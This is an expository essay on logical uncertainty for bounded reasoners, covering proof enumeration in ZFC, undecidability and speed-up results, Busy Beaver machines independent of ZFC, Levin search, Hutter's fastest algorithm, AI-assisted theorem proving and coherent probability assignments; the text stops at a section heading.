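# Logical uncertainty for bounded agents: why enumerating the theorems of ZFC is not enough

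## What logical uncertainty is, and the case for enumerating theorems

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who knows the definition of π has, in principle, everything needed to work out its 10^100th decimal digit, but cannot name it because no computer could reach it in a reasonable time. Most people, if they had to bet, would give each of the ten possible digits about a one in ten chance. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd. Nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run, and the digit is not random anyway, since nine of the ten guesses contradict the definition of π.

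Mathematicians often hold beliefs of this kind, such as views on how likely the Riemann hypothesis is to be true. If nobody has tested a large number N for divisors, a reasonable estimate of the probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, by the prime number theorem. For a thousand-digit number, this is about 1 in 2,300, even though whether the number is prime is already determined.

A bounded agent has limited time and memory and must act before it can finish all the relevant computation. Logicians, probability theorists and decision theorists have all studied how such an agent should form beliefs about unproved statements and act on those beliefs. One apparent way to avoid the question is to write a program that goes through every possible proof in order, and wait for it to prove or disprove a given statement.

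### Two ways of not knowing

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2015), in a report called *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, separate two kinds of ignorance with the help of a box. A ball goes in through one chute, some absurdly complicated machine carries it along, and it drops out of one of two other chutes. One observer does not know which machine the box contains. Another has the full blueprint and understands every lever, but has not had time to trace the ball's path. The observer without the blueprint is uncertain about the world. The observer with the blueprint is logically uncertain, and could settle the matter without touching the box. (Dropping a ball in and watching would also work, but that only amounts to letting the machine do the calculation.)

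*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty by asking whether "reasoning alone in a dark room" could change the belief. Reasoning can reveal what a known program outputs, but not how an unseen coin landed. Everyday problems usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. A poker player, for example, does not know which cards the opponent holds and may also fail to work out which hands those cards could make.

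Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about the world but assumes there is no uncertainty about what follows logically from one's beliefs. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 10^100th digit of π is 8. Then "the digit is not 7" follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of those must be certain that the digit is not 7, even before doing any calculation. This idealisation, in which a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

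Dropping it has the awkward result that a reasoner can give probability to something impossible. Take a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among all proofs shorter than 10^100 symbols. We can imagine the search succeeding or failing, but one of these outcomes is logically contradictory, and a reasoner who doesn't know which may give some probability to both.

### Proof, refutation and independence

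Unlike an argument in a mathematics journal, a formal proof can be checked by a machine that doesn't understand it. The proof is written in a formal system, which consists of an alphabet, rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences, a choice of certain sentences as axioms, and a few rules of inference, such as the rule that from "A" and "if A then B" one may write down "B". A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by one of the rules of inference. The last line is the statement proved.

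Arithmetic gives a small example. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two axioms, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Setting x = S(0) and y = 0 in the second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The first axiom gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Substituting this into the previous equation gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), or 1 + 1 = 2.

ZFC, short for Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the usual formal foundation of mathematics. Its axioms are statements about sets, such as that for any two sets there is a set containing exactly those two. Numbers, functions and computer programs can all be encoded as sets, so statements about primes or the output of a program can be expressed in ZFC. There are infinitely many axioms, but they follow a few fixed patterns, so a program can check whether a given statement is one of them.

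A sentence is provable in ZFC if some formal proof ends with it, refutable if some formal proof ends with its negation, and independent if neither exists. The standard example of an independent sentence is the continuum hypothesis, according to which no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. (All of this supposes that ZFC is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, and by a theorem of Gödel's a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.)

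No question about what a terminating program outputs is independent of ZFC, because one can turn the record of the run into a proof. For example, ZFC proves one answer to "what is the last digit of the trillionth prime?" and refutes the other nine. Anyone unsure of that digit lacks the time to compute it, and stronger axioms would not help.

### A goal stated in ZFC

A theorem enumerator is a program that checks every candidate proof in order and prints each statement it finds a proof of. The case for taking it seriously as a model of an agent with a clear purpose came up somewhat by accident in a long comment thread. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a June 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, argues against sweeping statements about what all minds do. Even among minds that a trillion bits can specify, such a statement has two to the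 trillionth power chances to be false.

Some readers thought that minds might converge anyway. One of them, whom a later commenter identifies as Will Newsome, suspected that reflective minds would end up close to Buddhahood. Commenters then argued about whether anyone could give a machine a fixed goal. One commenter argued that no goals are currently well understood, that there is no obvious way to hardcode one, and that a hardcoded goal might not last in a program that can modify itself. Commenters even disagreed about whether shape, alloy, size or the ability to hold paper together defines a paperclip.

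One commenter offered a counterexample to this: the goal "Find a valid proof of this theorem from the axioms of ZFC". The commenter thought an AI with that goal would not converge on Buddha. The counterexample is a good one. "Valid proof" is not vague the way "paperclip" is, because a checker can go through a proof line by line and either accept or reject it. Pursuing the goal takes no judgement either, because if the theorem has a proof, an enumerator will reach it, however long that takes.

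The reply did not dispute this, but objected that the example "doesn't take into account logical uncertainty". It argued that writing a program that eventually computes the answer is easy, and that the remaining work is to do the same thing faster than brute force while provably keeping the same goal. According to the reply, a far more interesting question is which answer to name when there is no time to find the correct one, and correctness is merely a heuristic for when there is enough time to reflect on what to do.

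One objection asked what makes the bounded case more interesting, since an agent can just think for some time and then output the best answer it has. The reply was a challenge to formalise that procedure. Picking the best answer requires a way to compare answers without knowing which are correct, and a proof checker doesn't provide one because it can only verify finished proofs.

Mathematicians do make such comparisons informally. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In 1995 Ramaré showed that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture because of this result, but they could not say how much evidence it provides.

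The reply includes two further points in parentheses, both of which matter a good deal. The first is that the agent could be controlling which answer is correct. This isn't a problem when the question is about a digit of the trillionth prime, since nothing a machine does will change that digit. But if the question is "will the first symbol this machine prints be a 7?", the machine makes "yes" the right answer by printing 7. The objection therefore applies to questions that depend on the agent's own behaviour, and an agent that must choose between actions faces such a question whenever it asks what would happen if it took one of them.

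The other is that proving theorems needs working hardware, and managing hardware requires decisions about the world that cannot wait for a theorem. The same goes for self-improvement, where any non-trivial change might turn the program away from its original question. An earlier comment in the thread gives an example. A program comparing its present utility function Ub with a candidate Ua might switch to Ua in order to be better off, because Ua gives some outcome x a higher score, Ua(x) > Ub(x). It should have judged the switch by Ub alone. According to the comment, ruling out such mistakes requires every other part of the program to have a fixed and well-understood relationship to the goal.

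I think this last point is a weaker objection to the plain enumerator than to anything one would want to build in its place. A fixed program on a reliable machine doesn't manage or rewrite anything, so it has no occasion to lose its goal, but this also means it can't speed itself up.

The reply closed by calling the problem of finding provably correct answers solved "to an extent" and the problem of finding the best available answer unsolved. The second problem remained unsolved for some years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, which announced the paper by Soares and Fallenstein, still stated that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed. The best-known attempt at one is the criterion that Garrabrant and his co-authors proposed the following year, which requires that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's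 probabilities.

### Ten seconds for the trillionth prime

The forum post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* illustrates the problem with a game. A robot has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime, and it gets a cookie if it is right. It can't calculate the answer in that time, but guessing is still better than not answering.

Some guesses are also better than others. A prime that large cannot end in an even digit or 5, because it would then be divisible by 2 or 5. That leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9, and a robot that knows nothing more should be indifferent among them. One question in the post is whether it even makes sense to be indifferent between the real answer and an impossible one. Three of the four remaining digits are as impossible as 2, but the robot has not had time to find out which.

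### Three guarantees

Enumerating theorems guarantees that the robot will halt with a correct answer. The robot searches for a proof of any of the ten sentences "the last digit is 0", "the last digit is 1" and so on. One of those proofs exists, so the search ends, and the robot then knows that it has the answer.

Convergence in the limit is a weaker requirement, which E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each studied in 1965 papers. A program may change its answer finitely many times, as long as its last answer is right, and it need not indicate which answer is the last. For example, a program asked whether ZFC proves a given sentence can output "no" at the start, run the enumerator, and switch to "yes" if the sentence appears. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up right, even for independent sentences. But a reader who still sees "no" after a thousand years cannot tell whether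 that answer will change. If ZFC is consistent, no program can halt with the correct answer to this question for every sentence.

Neither promise covers the answer displayed at the tenth second. A program that displays "2" for a million years and then changes to the right digit still converges. The robot needs a good answer at every deadline, meaning one that makes sensible use of the computation done so far. "Good" cannot mean "correct", because the robot has no way to work out the correct answer in time.

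The forum post proposes a procedure of this kind. The robot proves what it can and spreads its probability as evenly as possible over whatever it has not ruled out. At the start, it has not proved that the ten digits exclude one another, so each gets probability 1/2. Once it proves that exactly one digit is right, each gets 1/10. After it rules out the even digits and 5, the remaining four get 1/4 each. With enough time, it would prove which digit is right and give that digit probability 1.

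The post's stated aim is for the correct answer to become more probable the longer the robot runs, but in its own numbers that probability does not rise steadily. Suppose exactly one of three statements A, B and C is true, and the robot discovers this in steps. It proves that at least one holds, then that A and B cannot both hold, then that A and C cannot, and finally that B and C cannot. The probability of A starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/7, 2/5, 1/4 and then 1/3. Just before the final step, B and C each have probability 1/2 and A has 1/4, only because of the order in which the proofs arrived. If A is true and the robot has to answer at that point, it will choose wrongly, whereas at the start it would at least have had a three-way tie.

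Garrabrant and colleagues require more than convergence but less than a guarantee at every deadline. Given an endless list of sentences that a fast program can write out, the reasoner must assign good probabilities to the nth sentence by the nth day. For example, putting 2n negation signs in front of a trivially true sentence gives a true sentence for every n, and a good reasoner should learn this pattern instead of cancelling the signs pair by pair each time. In their definition, a reasoner assigns the probabilities p_n to the sentences φ_n "in a timely manner" if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that |P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for all n > N, where P_n(φ_n) is the probability the reasoner gives to the nth sentence on day n.

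This requirement is much stronger than eventual correctness about each sentence separately, because the reasoner has to keep pace with the list even when proofs of its later members take far longer than n days to find. But the definition does not limit how large N may be, so a reasoner can satisfy it and still give poor answers on any particular day, including the day someone asks it about the trillionth prime.

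## How proof enumeration works, how long it takes and how far it can be sped up

A theorem enumerator needs only a proof checker and a way to list strings of symbols. To settle a statement φ, such as "the last digit of the trillionth prime is 3", it can run as follows:

1. Start with n = 1.
2. List all strings of n symbols in alphabetical order and check whether each is a valid ZFC proof.
3. If a valid proof ends with φ, print "proved" and stop. If it ends with the negation of φ, print "refuted" and stop.
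4. If no string of n symbols does either, add 1 to n and go back to step 2.

Only finitely many strings come before any given string, so the program eventually reaches every proof. We assume from here on that ZFC is consistent. The program then prints "proved" for every provable statement and "refuted" for every refutable one, and it runs forever on independent statements.

Waiting for a proof or disproof therefore never reveals that a statement is independent. Mathematicians used other methods to establish that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent. An enumerator of ZFC's theorems will eventually print "if ZFC is consistent, then ZFC does not prove the continuum hypothesis", but if ZFC is consistent, it will never print the hypothesis or its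 negation.

### No computable limit on the wait

Waiting for a proof would be more useful if we knew when to stop. Suppose a computable function b gave, for every provable statement φ, a number of steps within which the enumerator would find a proof. A program D could then decide whether ZFC proves any given statement φ. It would compute b(φ), run the enumerator for that many steps, and answer "provable" if a proof had appeared and "not provable" otherwise.

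To see that D cannot exist, write another program Q, which asks D whether ZFC proves the sentence "Q prints 0" and then does the opposite. It prints 1 if D answers "provable" and 0 if D answers "not provable". (A standard trick lets a program contain a description of itself, so Q can ask about Q.)

If D outputs "provable", Q prints 1, and we can turn the record of that run into a ZFC proof that Q prints 1. If D were right, ZFC would also prove that Q prints 0, which contradicts its consistency. If D outputs "not provable", Q prints 0, and the record of that run gives a ZFC proof that Q prints 0. D is wrong in both cases, so no such function b exists.

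Stronger axioms would not help. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, state the result for every consistent theory that contains a little arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. A weaker language can help, though only in principle. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and an algorithm from around 1930 decides every sentence in it. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that, for every large enough n, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentence of length n, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a sentence of 100 symbols could take 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308. Goldbach's conjecture also can't be stated in this language, because it lacks multiplication.

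### Short statements with long proofs

The undecidability argument shows that long waits must exist, but not what causes them. Consider the sentence G, "ZFC has no proof of this sentence shorter than 10^100 symbols". If G had a proof that short, G would be false, and verifying the proof within ZFC would disprove G. ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, G has no proof that short and is therefore true. G is also provable in ZFC, by checking that no string shorter than 10^100 symbols is a proof of G. Although G fits on one line, every proof of it has at least 10^100 symbols.

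The argument in the last paragraph is a short proof of G, but it assumes that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove. Adding "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom shortens the proof of G from at least 10^100 symbols to perhaps a few pages when written out in full.

Gödel had announced a general result of this kind, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. He compared systems of arithmetic of increasing strength, each of which adds sets of the objects covered by the one below it. For any computable function h and any two consecutive systems, infinitely many sentences provable in both have a shortest proof of more than h(k) lines in the weaker system, where k is the number of lines in the shortest proof in the stronger one. So the choice of axioms can change the wait by more than any factor one specifies. But no choice of axioms gives a general time limit, because the argument against D applies to the stronger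 system too.

Sometimes ZFC has a short proof that a long proof exists. One example is G, the sentence stating that G itself has no proof under 10^100 symbols. If G has a proof under that length, it is provable. If it has none, checking every candidate under that length proves G. Rohit Parikh published a theorem about such sentences in 1971. Dean and Naibo fairly consider the known examples contrived, since sentences about their own proofs are a poor guide to how long the proof of an ordinary statement in number theory will be.

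### A 215-state machine that ZFC cannot settle

A program whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle is also easy to describe. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that searches for a ZFC proof that it will never stop, and stops if it finds one. If it stopped, ZFC would prove that it never stops, and the record of the run would prove that it does. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever and ZFC cannot prove that it does.

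To measure how small such a program can be, researchers usually write it as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it does next, so the number of states measures the length of the program.

In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), Aaronson announced that his student Adam Yedidia had built a Turing machine with 7,918 states whose behavior is independent of ZFC. Their paper, *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016), gives 7,910. They estimated that a machine searching directly for a contradiction in ZFC would need millions of states, so Yedidia instead encoded a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman.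 Most of the remaining saving came from a small interpreter of about 4,000 states, which runs a program that the machine first writes onto its tape. The machine runs forever if a certain theory stronger than ZFC is consistent, but ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* points out that this depends on a result whose proof Friedman has not published.

Later machines went back to the direct search and were far smaller. Stefan O'Rear had one with 748 states by the end of May 2016, though according to Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, the first careful account of it was Johannes Riebel's bachelor's thesis seven years later. Andrew Wade reached 432 states in August 2025. Four more records followed in October 2026, and on the 21st Vladimir Reshetnikov got down to 215, the smallest in BusyBeaverWiki's table. These machines list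 the proofs of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halt if they find a proof of 0 = 1. (ZF and ZFC can prove that exactly the same machines run forever.) So ZFC can't settle whether such a theorem enumerator will ever print 0 = 1.

ZFC can settle the behaviour of every machine with five states or fewer. The fifth Busy Beaver number, BB(5), is the largest number of steps that a five-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting. Its value is 47,176,870, according to a preprint announced in BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). Any five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever. But BB(n) grows faster than any computable function of n, so no formula gives such a cut-off for machines of every size. The smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

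### How far brute force gets

Enumerating proofs can be too slow for an agent with a deadline even when ZFC settles the statement. Suppose a computer checks 10^18 strings a second, which is about the number of arithmetic operations the largest supercomputers perform in a second. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, or about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, so in that time the computer would check about 4.4 × 10^35 strings. There are 2^118 − 2 strings of 1 to 117 bits, or about 3.3 × 10^35, so a computer checking shorter strings first would finish those but not all the strings of 118 bits.

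At eight bits per character, 117 bits is fourteen characters. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 includes the line S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), which has nineteen characters without the spaces. A computer a million times as fast could reach proofs 20 bits longer, or two and a half characters.

A more efficient program would build only valid proofs, line by line. If ten different lines could follow at every step, it would generate all proofs of up to 35 lines in the same time. That would be enough to prove some textbook exercises, but the number of proofs still grows exponentially with their length.

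Gödel asked in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956 whether this growth is avoidable. He wanted to know how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. If the number grew only like n or n², he thought, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, because if it found no proof for a large enough n, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. The modern form of his question is whether P = NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most complexity theorists think they cannot, but nobody has proved it.

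### Levin search

One can also match the best machine without knowing which machine it is. Leonid Levin described how in 1973, in the paper that also introduced NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook. His method, a form of universal search called Levin search, applies to inversion problems, where the task is to take a quickly computable function g and a target x and find some y with g(y) = x. Factoring is an inversion problem in which g multiplies two numbers, and proof search is one in which g takes a proof and returns its last line.

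Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the method as a series of rounds with budgets of t = 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In each round, every program p of up to log₂ t bits runs for t·2^(−l(p)) steps, where l(p) is its length in bits. In a round of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The method checks any output with g and stops at the first correct answer. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total number of steps in a round within the budget.

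Suppose the best program for the job has l bits and needs t* steps, including the check. In a round with a budget of T steps, its share is T·2^(−l) steps, so it succeeds in the first round where this share is at least t*. The rounds up to and including that one take 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T. If the program's share is exactly t*, the total is less than 2^(l+1)·t*. At worst, the program just missed finishing in the previous round, and the bound doubles to 2^(l+2)·t*.

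The factor 2^(l+1) does not depend on the target x. So if some unknown program finds proofs in a time that grows only like n², Levin search, which anyone could write down today, does too. But for a 100-bit program that finishes in one second, the search could take 2^101 seconds, or about 2.5 × 10^30, which is trillions of times the age of the universe.

The search can divide its time among programs in any shares that add up to at most 1, whether or not they depend on length. A program with share q then takes about 1/q times its own running time to finish, so a good guess about which programs are promising can save far more time than a faster computer. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 to let new programs refer to solutions of earlier problems, which makes useful programs shorter and so gives them larger shares.

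Levin search also has to check every output, and there is no known way to check a proposed last digit of the trillionth prime much faster than computing it. If a program prints only "3", that output is not enough to show that the answer is correct.

### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids checking individual answers by looking for a proof about the whole program. His algorithm M starts with any program p* that gives the right answers, however slowly, and an input x. For the robot in the prime-guessing game, p* could find the nth prime by trial division, with n set to a trillion. M then runs three processes side by side:

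- Process A gets 10% of the computing time and enumerates proofs. It looks for proofs whose last line says that, for every input y, some program p gives the same output as p* and takes at most t(y) steps. When it finds one, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
- Process B, also with 10%, works out the time limit t(x) for the actual input x, for all pairs on the list at once. Each pair gets a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t)), as in Levin search. B keeps a note of the program with the lowest limit so far.
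- Process C gets the other 80% and produces the answer. It runs the best program so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time with whichever program is now the best. Until B finds something better, that program is p*. When a run finishes, C prints the output and stops everything.

Now take any program p that some proof f pairs with a time limit t_p. Hutter shows that M's running time is at most

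5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p.

The constant c_p covers the search for f. There are fewer than 2^(l(f)+1) strings no longer than f, and checking each takes at most a fixed multiple of l(f)², written O(l(f)²). Process A runs at a tenth of full speed, which multiplies the time by 10. C may be in the middle of a long run when the better program arrives, which can multiply the time by another 4. Together these give c_p = 40·2^(l(f)+1)·O(l(f)²).

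The middle term covers the work of process B, where time_tp(x) is the time to compute the limit t_p(x) and d_p = 40·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)).

The factor of 5 comes from C's doubling and its 80% share of the computing time. The run that succeeds has at most 2·t_p(x) steps, so all the runs together have at most 4·t_p(x), and dividing by 0.8 gives 5·t_p(x). Neither c_p nor d_p depends on x. For large inputs, M therefore takes at most five times the proved time limit of any provably correct program, as long as the limit is easy to compute.

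Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about 2n³ operations, and Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81. Nobody knows whether some method takes only about n² log n. If one does, and a proof of its correctness and speed exists, then M already multiplies large matrices in time proportional to n² log n, even though nobody has discovered it.

M's speed guarantee is compatible with a 1967 theorem of Manuel Blum's because it covers only programs that have a correctness proof and a good time limit that is easy to compute. Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves them there is another that is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. M also solves such a problem, so some program p is far faster than M. If p had both a correctness proof and such a time limit, M would be at most about five times slower than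 p on large inputs, which contradicts the choice of p. So p lacks at least one of them.

M would not accept itself as a program to run. If ZFC were inconsistent, process A would find proofs of false claims, and M might then run a wrong program. Proving in ZFC that M always agrees with p* would therefore also prove that ZFC is consistent, which cannot be done within ZFC. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing this out.

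The main practical problem is the size of the constants. For a 1,000-bit proof, 40·2^1001 is about 8.6 × 10^302, excluding the time to check each string. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, and a proof that a fast algorithm is correct would surely be much longer. M could store the proofs it has found and spend the time c_p only once for many inputs. But process B has to start again with every new input, and if p and t_p together have 1,000 bits, d_p is also above 10^302.

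Until a useful proof arrives, process C runs p*, and this takes at most about five times as long as running p* alone. On any input that anyone will ever try, M therefore only runs the already slow p* more slowly. Hutter acknowledges that the constants seem to rule out a direct implementation and suggests replacing the blind enumeration with a better theorem prover.

### What a faster program leaves out

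Hutter's theorem does meet one demand from the comment thread about goals stated in ZFC, for something faster than brute force that provably keeps the same goal. M replaces a slow program with a faster one only after proving that both give the same output on every input, so the replacement cannot turn it to a different question. (The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, also uses a proof searcher.)

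But M doesn't help the robot that has to name a digit after ten seconds. It prints nothing until a program has finished, and nothing on its list favours 3 over 7. At most, the robot might be able to use a time limit from process B to work out whether the answer will arrive in time, but if it won't, the robot still has to guess.

Hutter's earlier design AIXItl does choose an action at every time step. It is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can implement AIXI exactly, so AIXItl considers only policies that are at most l bits long and take at most t computation steps to choose each action. Each policy must also estimate its own future reward, and AIXItl admits a policy only if there is a proof that the policy never overestimates.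 It then takes the action chosen by the admitted policy with the highest estimate.

AIXItl can choose before everything is known, and in Hutter's sense it is at least as good as any other agent limited to time t per move and a size of l bits. However, its own computing time per move is of order t·2^l, which is far more than t. To do as well as a 1,000-bit policy that needs one second per move, AIXItl would need about 10^301 seconds per move.

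### Theorem provers that guess well

An obvious objection is that machines now prove difficult theorems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its systems had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher, had bet Aaronson $100 that no AI would do this by December 2026.

Researchers in mathematics have begun to use such systems too. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, helped with a tentative proof of a Busy Beaver value for Fractran, a programming language in which every program is a list of fractions. Two of the October 2026 records for machines that ZFC cannot settle involved ChatGPT. Reshetnikov used Claude to write the formal verification of his 215-state machine in Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

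None of these systems goes through strings in alphabetical order. Some older provers use machine learning to pick known theorems that are likely to help prove a new one, based on patterns in a library of existing proofs. Pantsar's *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research* describes DeepMind's AlphaProof as a language model combined with a rule-based system. The model suggests steps that look promising, and the rules keep invalid steps out of the proof.

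Good suggestions can greatly shorten the search for a proof. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with 1,000 options at each step. Trying every combination takes up to 10^90 attempts. If a model suggests the right step half the time, the search takes about 2^30 attempts on average, or a billion, which a large computer could manage. If the model is right nine times out of ten, the average falls to about 24. This is still Levin search, but likely steps get a larger share of the running time, so the program tries them first.

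Dean and Naibo nevertheless argue that finding proofs will stay hard for machines. They treat this as the problem of deciding whether a given statement is provable. No algorithm can do this for theories as strong as ZFC, and even for weak, decidable theories it often takes impossibly long. They conclude that no computer anyone can build will make open questions in mathematics easy in general. Parallel hardware doesn't change this, because any real chip can do only a fixed amount of work at once.

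All of that concerns arbitrary statements, but mathematicians ask about particular ones, and a problem that is hopeless in general can be easy in the cases that come up. Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves and consider it serious. They know of no systematic account of the difficulty of the questions mathematicians choose.

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a claim about the axioms of Boolean algebra that dated from the 1930s. Runs with other settings had failed over several weeks. The successful run took eight days and derived 49,548 equations, and the resulting proof has 13 lines. If the conjecture had been false, EQP could not have shown that and would have kept searching.

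In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a program for propositional logic to show that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with a² + b² = c². This can be avoided if the numbers stop at 7,824. The problem had 3,745 variables, or about 10^1127 combinations of colours, and the proof takes up more than 200 terabytes.

The most recent of the three is FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023 that looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote small programs for choosing points, and the system scored them by the size of the cap sets they built and gave the best ones back to the model as examples. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record of 496.

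According to Dean and Naibo, all three are forms of brute force, and all three settled questions of a simple logical form, namely whether there is an object that passes a test a computer can carry out. A search can confirm that such an object exists by finding one. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about every even number, so a search could refute it by finding a counterexample, but checking even numbers can never prove it.

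This distinction is weaker than it looks, because "ZFC proves Goldbach's conjecture" is also a claim that some object, in this case a proof, passes a test. Dean and Naibo accept this, and in a guest post about the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they say that nothing in principle prevents a machine from settling a famous open problem in this way. They also wrote that no machine had yet settled an important open question, but the journal version appeared in October 2025, so that claim may now be out of date.

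"Brute force" may not be the right description of FunSearch either. It needed about 2.5 million rounds, while there are more than 10^1975 possible sets in eight dimensions. Dean and Naibo note that the language model was not trained specifically on cap sets, and they leave open whether its success has an explanation or was good luck. Either way, almost all of the reduction in search came from choosing where to search.

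The part of their argument that rests on theorems still holds. A prover that is good at choosing which steps to try still has no time limit that holds for every provable statement, and it can still run forever without showing whether a statement is false, independent or just hard. The success of such provers also does little to support enumeration, because it comes from estimates about steps not yet verified, which an enumerator doesn't use. If a robot's ten seconds run out before its prover finds a proof, the robot might use these estimates, but they are estimates of which step is worth trying next. Nothing in the way the prover works requires its scores for "the digit is 3" and "the digit is not 3" to add up to 1, or ensures that statements with a score of 0.7 turn out true about 70% of the time.

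## What makes a provisional probability good

A provisional probability is the probability a reasoner gives to a statement before proving or refuting it. Probability theory thoroughly covers how such probabilities should add up, but it doesn't account for reasoners with limited time, such as a robot that has ten seconds to guess a digit.

### Coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 coherent, relative to a theory such as ZFC, if it meets two conditions:

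1. If the theory proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other rules follow from these. "φ or not φ" is a theorem and its two halves exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. A refutable sentence gets probability 0 because its negation is provable. Different coherent choices of P can assign different probabilities to an independent sentence, such as 0.2 or 0.9 for the continuum hypothesis.

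Coherence does, however, fix the probability of a halting program's output. ZFC proves what the program prints, so a coherent P gives that output probability 1. For the last digit of the trillionth prime, it gives 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. The robot would do well to put 1/4 on each of 1, 3, 7 and 9, but that assignment is incoherent.

### Why no program computes a coherent distribution

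A coherent P would at least be useful if we could compute it, since it would tell the robot the digit. Suppose that ZFC is consistent and that some program computes a P that is coherent over ZFC. A second program R could then round the values, answering "yes" if P(φ) is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. R would say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and it could say either to an independent one. (If the program for P gives only approximations, R can use one that is accurate to within 1/4. Provable sentences then come out at 3/4 or more and refutable ones at 1/4 or less.)

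A variant of the program Q that ruled out a general time limit on proof search also rules out R. It runs R on the sentence "Q prints 0". If R outputs "yes", Q prints 1 and ZFC refutes the sentence. If R outputs "no", Q prints 0 and ZFC proves it. Either way R is wrong about a sentence that ZFC settles, so R cannot exist, and neither can the program for P.

Logicians call two sets recursively inseparable if no program that always halts answers "yes" for every member of one set and "no" for every member of the other. Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, notes that the provable and refutable sentences of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, have a stronger property. Given any two programs that list non-overlapping sets, one containing all the provable sentences and the other all the refutable ones, a single procedure can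 compute a sentence that is in neither set.

Letting R decline to answer doesn't remove the obstacle if R must still answer every provable and refutable sentence correctly. Imamura (2026) shows this in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* for question-answering systems that can say "yes", "no" or "abstain". The obstacle disappears for decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic.

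Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) reach the same conclusion for Peano arithmetic by a different argument in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. Given a program for P, they go through the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to a list, choosing whichever the program first shows to leave the whole list with a probability above 0. At least one of the two always does, so the procedure never gets stuck. Because a list with positive probability contains no contradiction, the result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence of arithmetic and whose members a program can recognise. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory.

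### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

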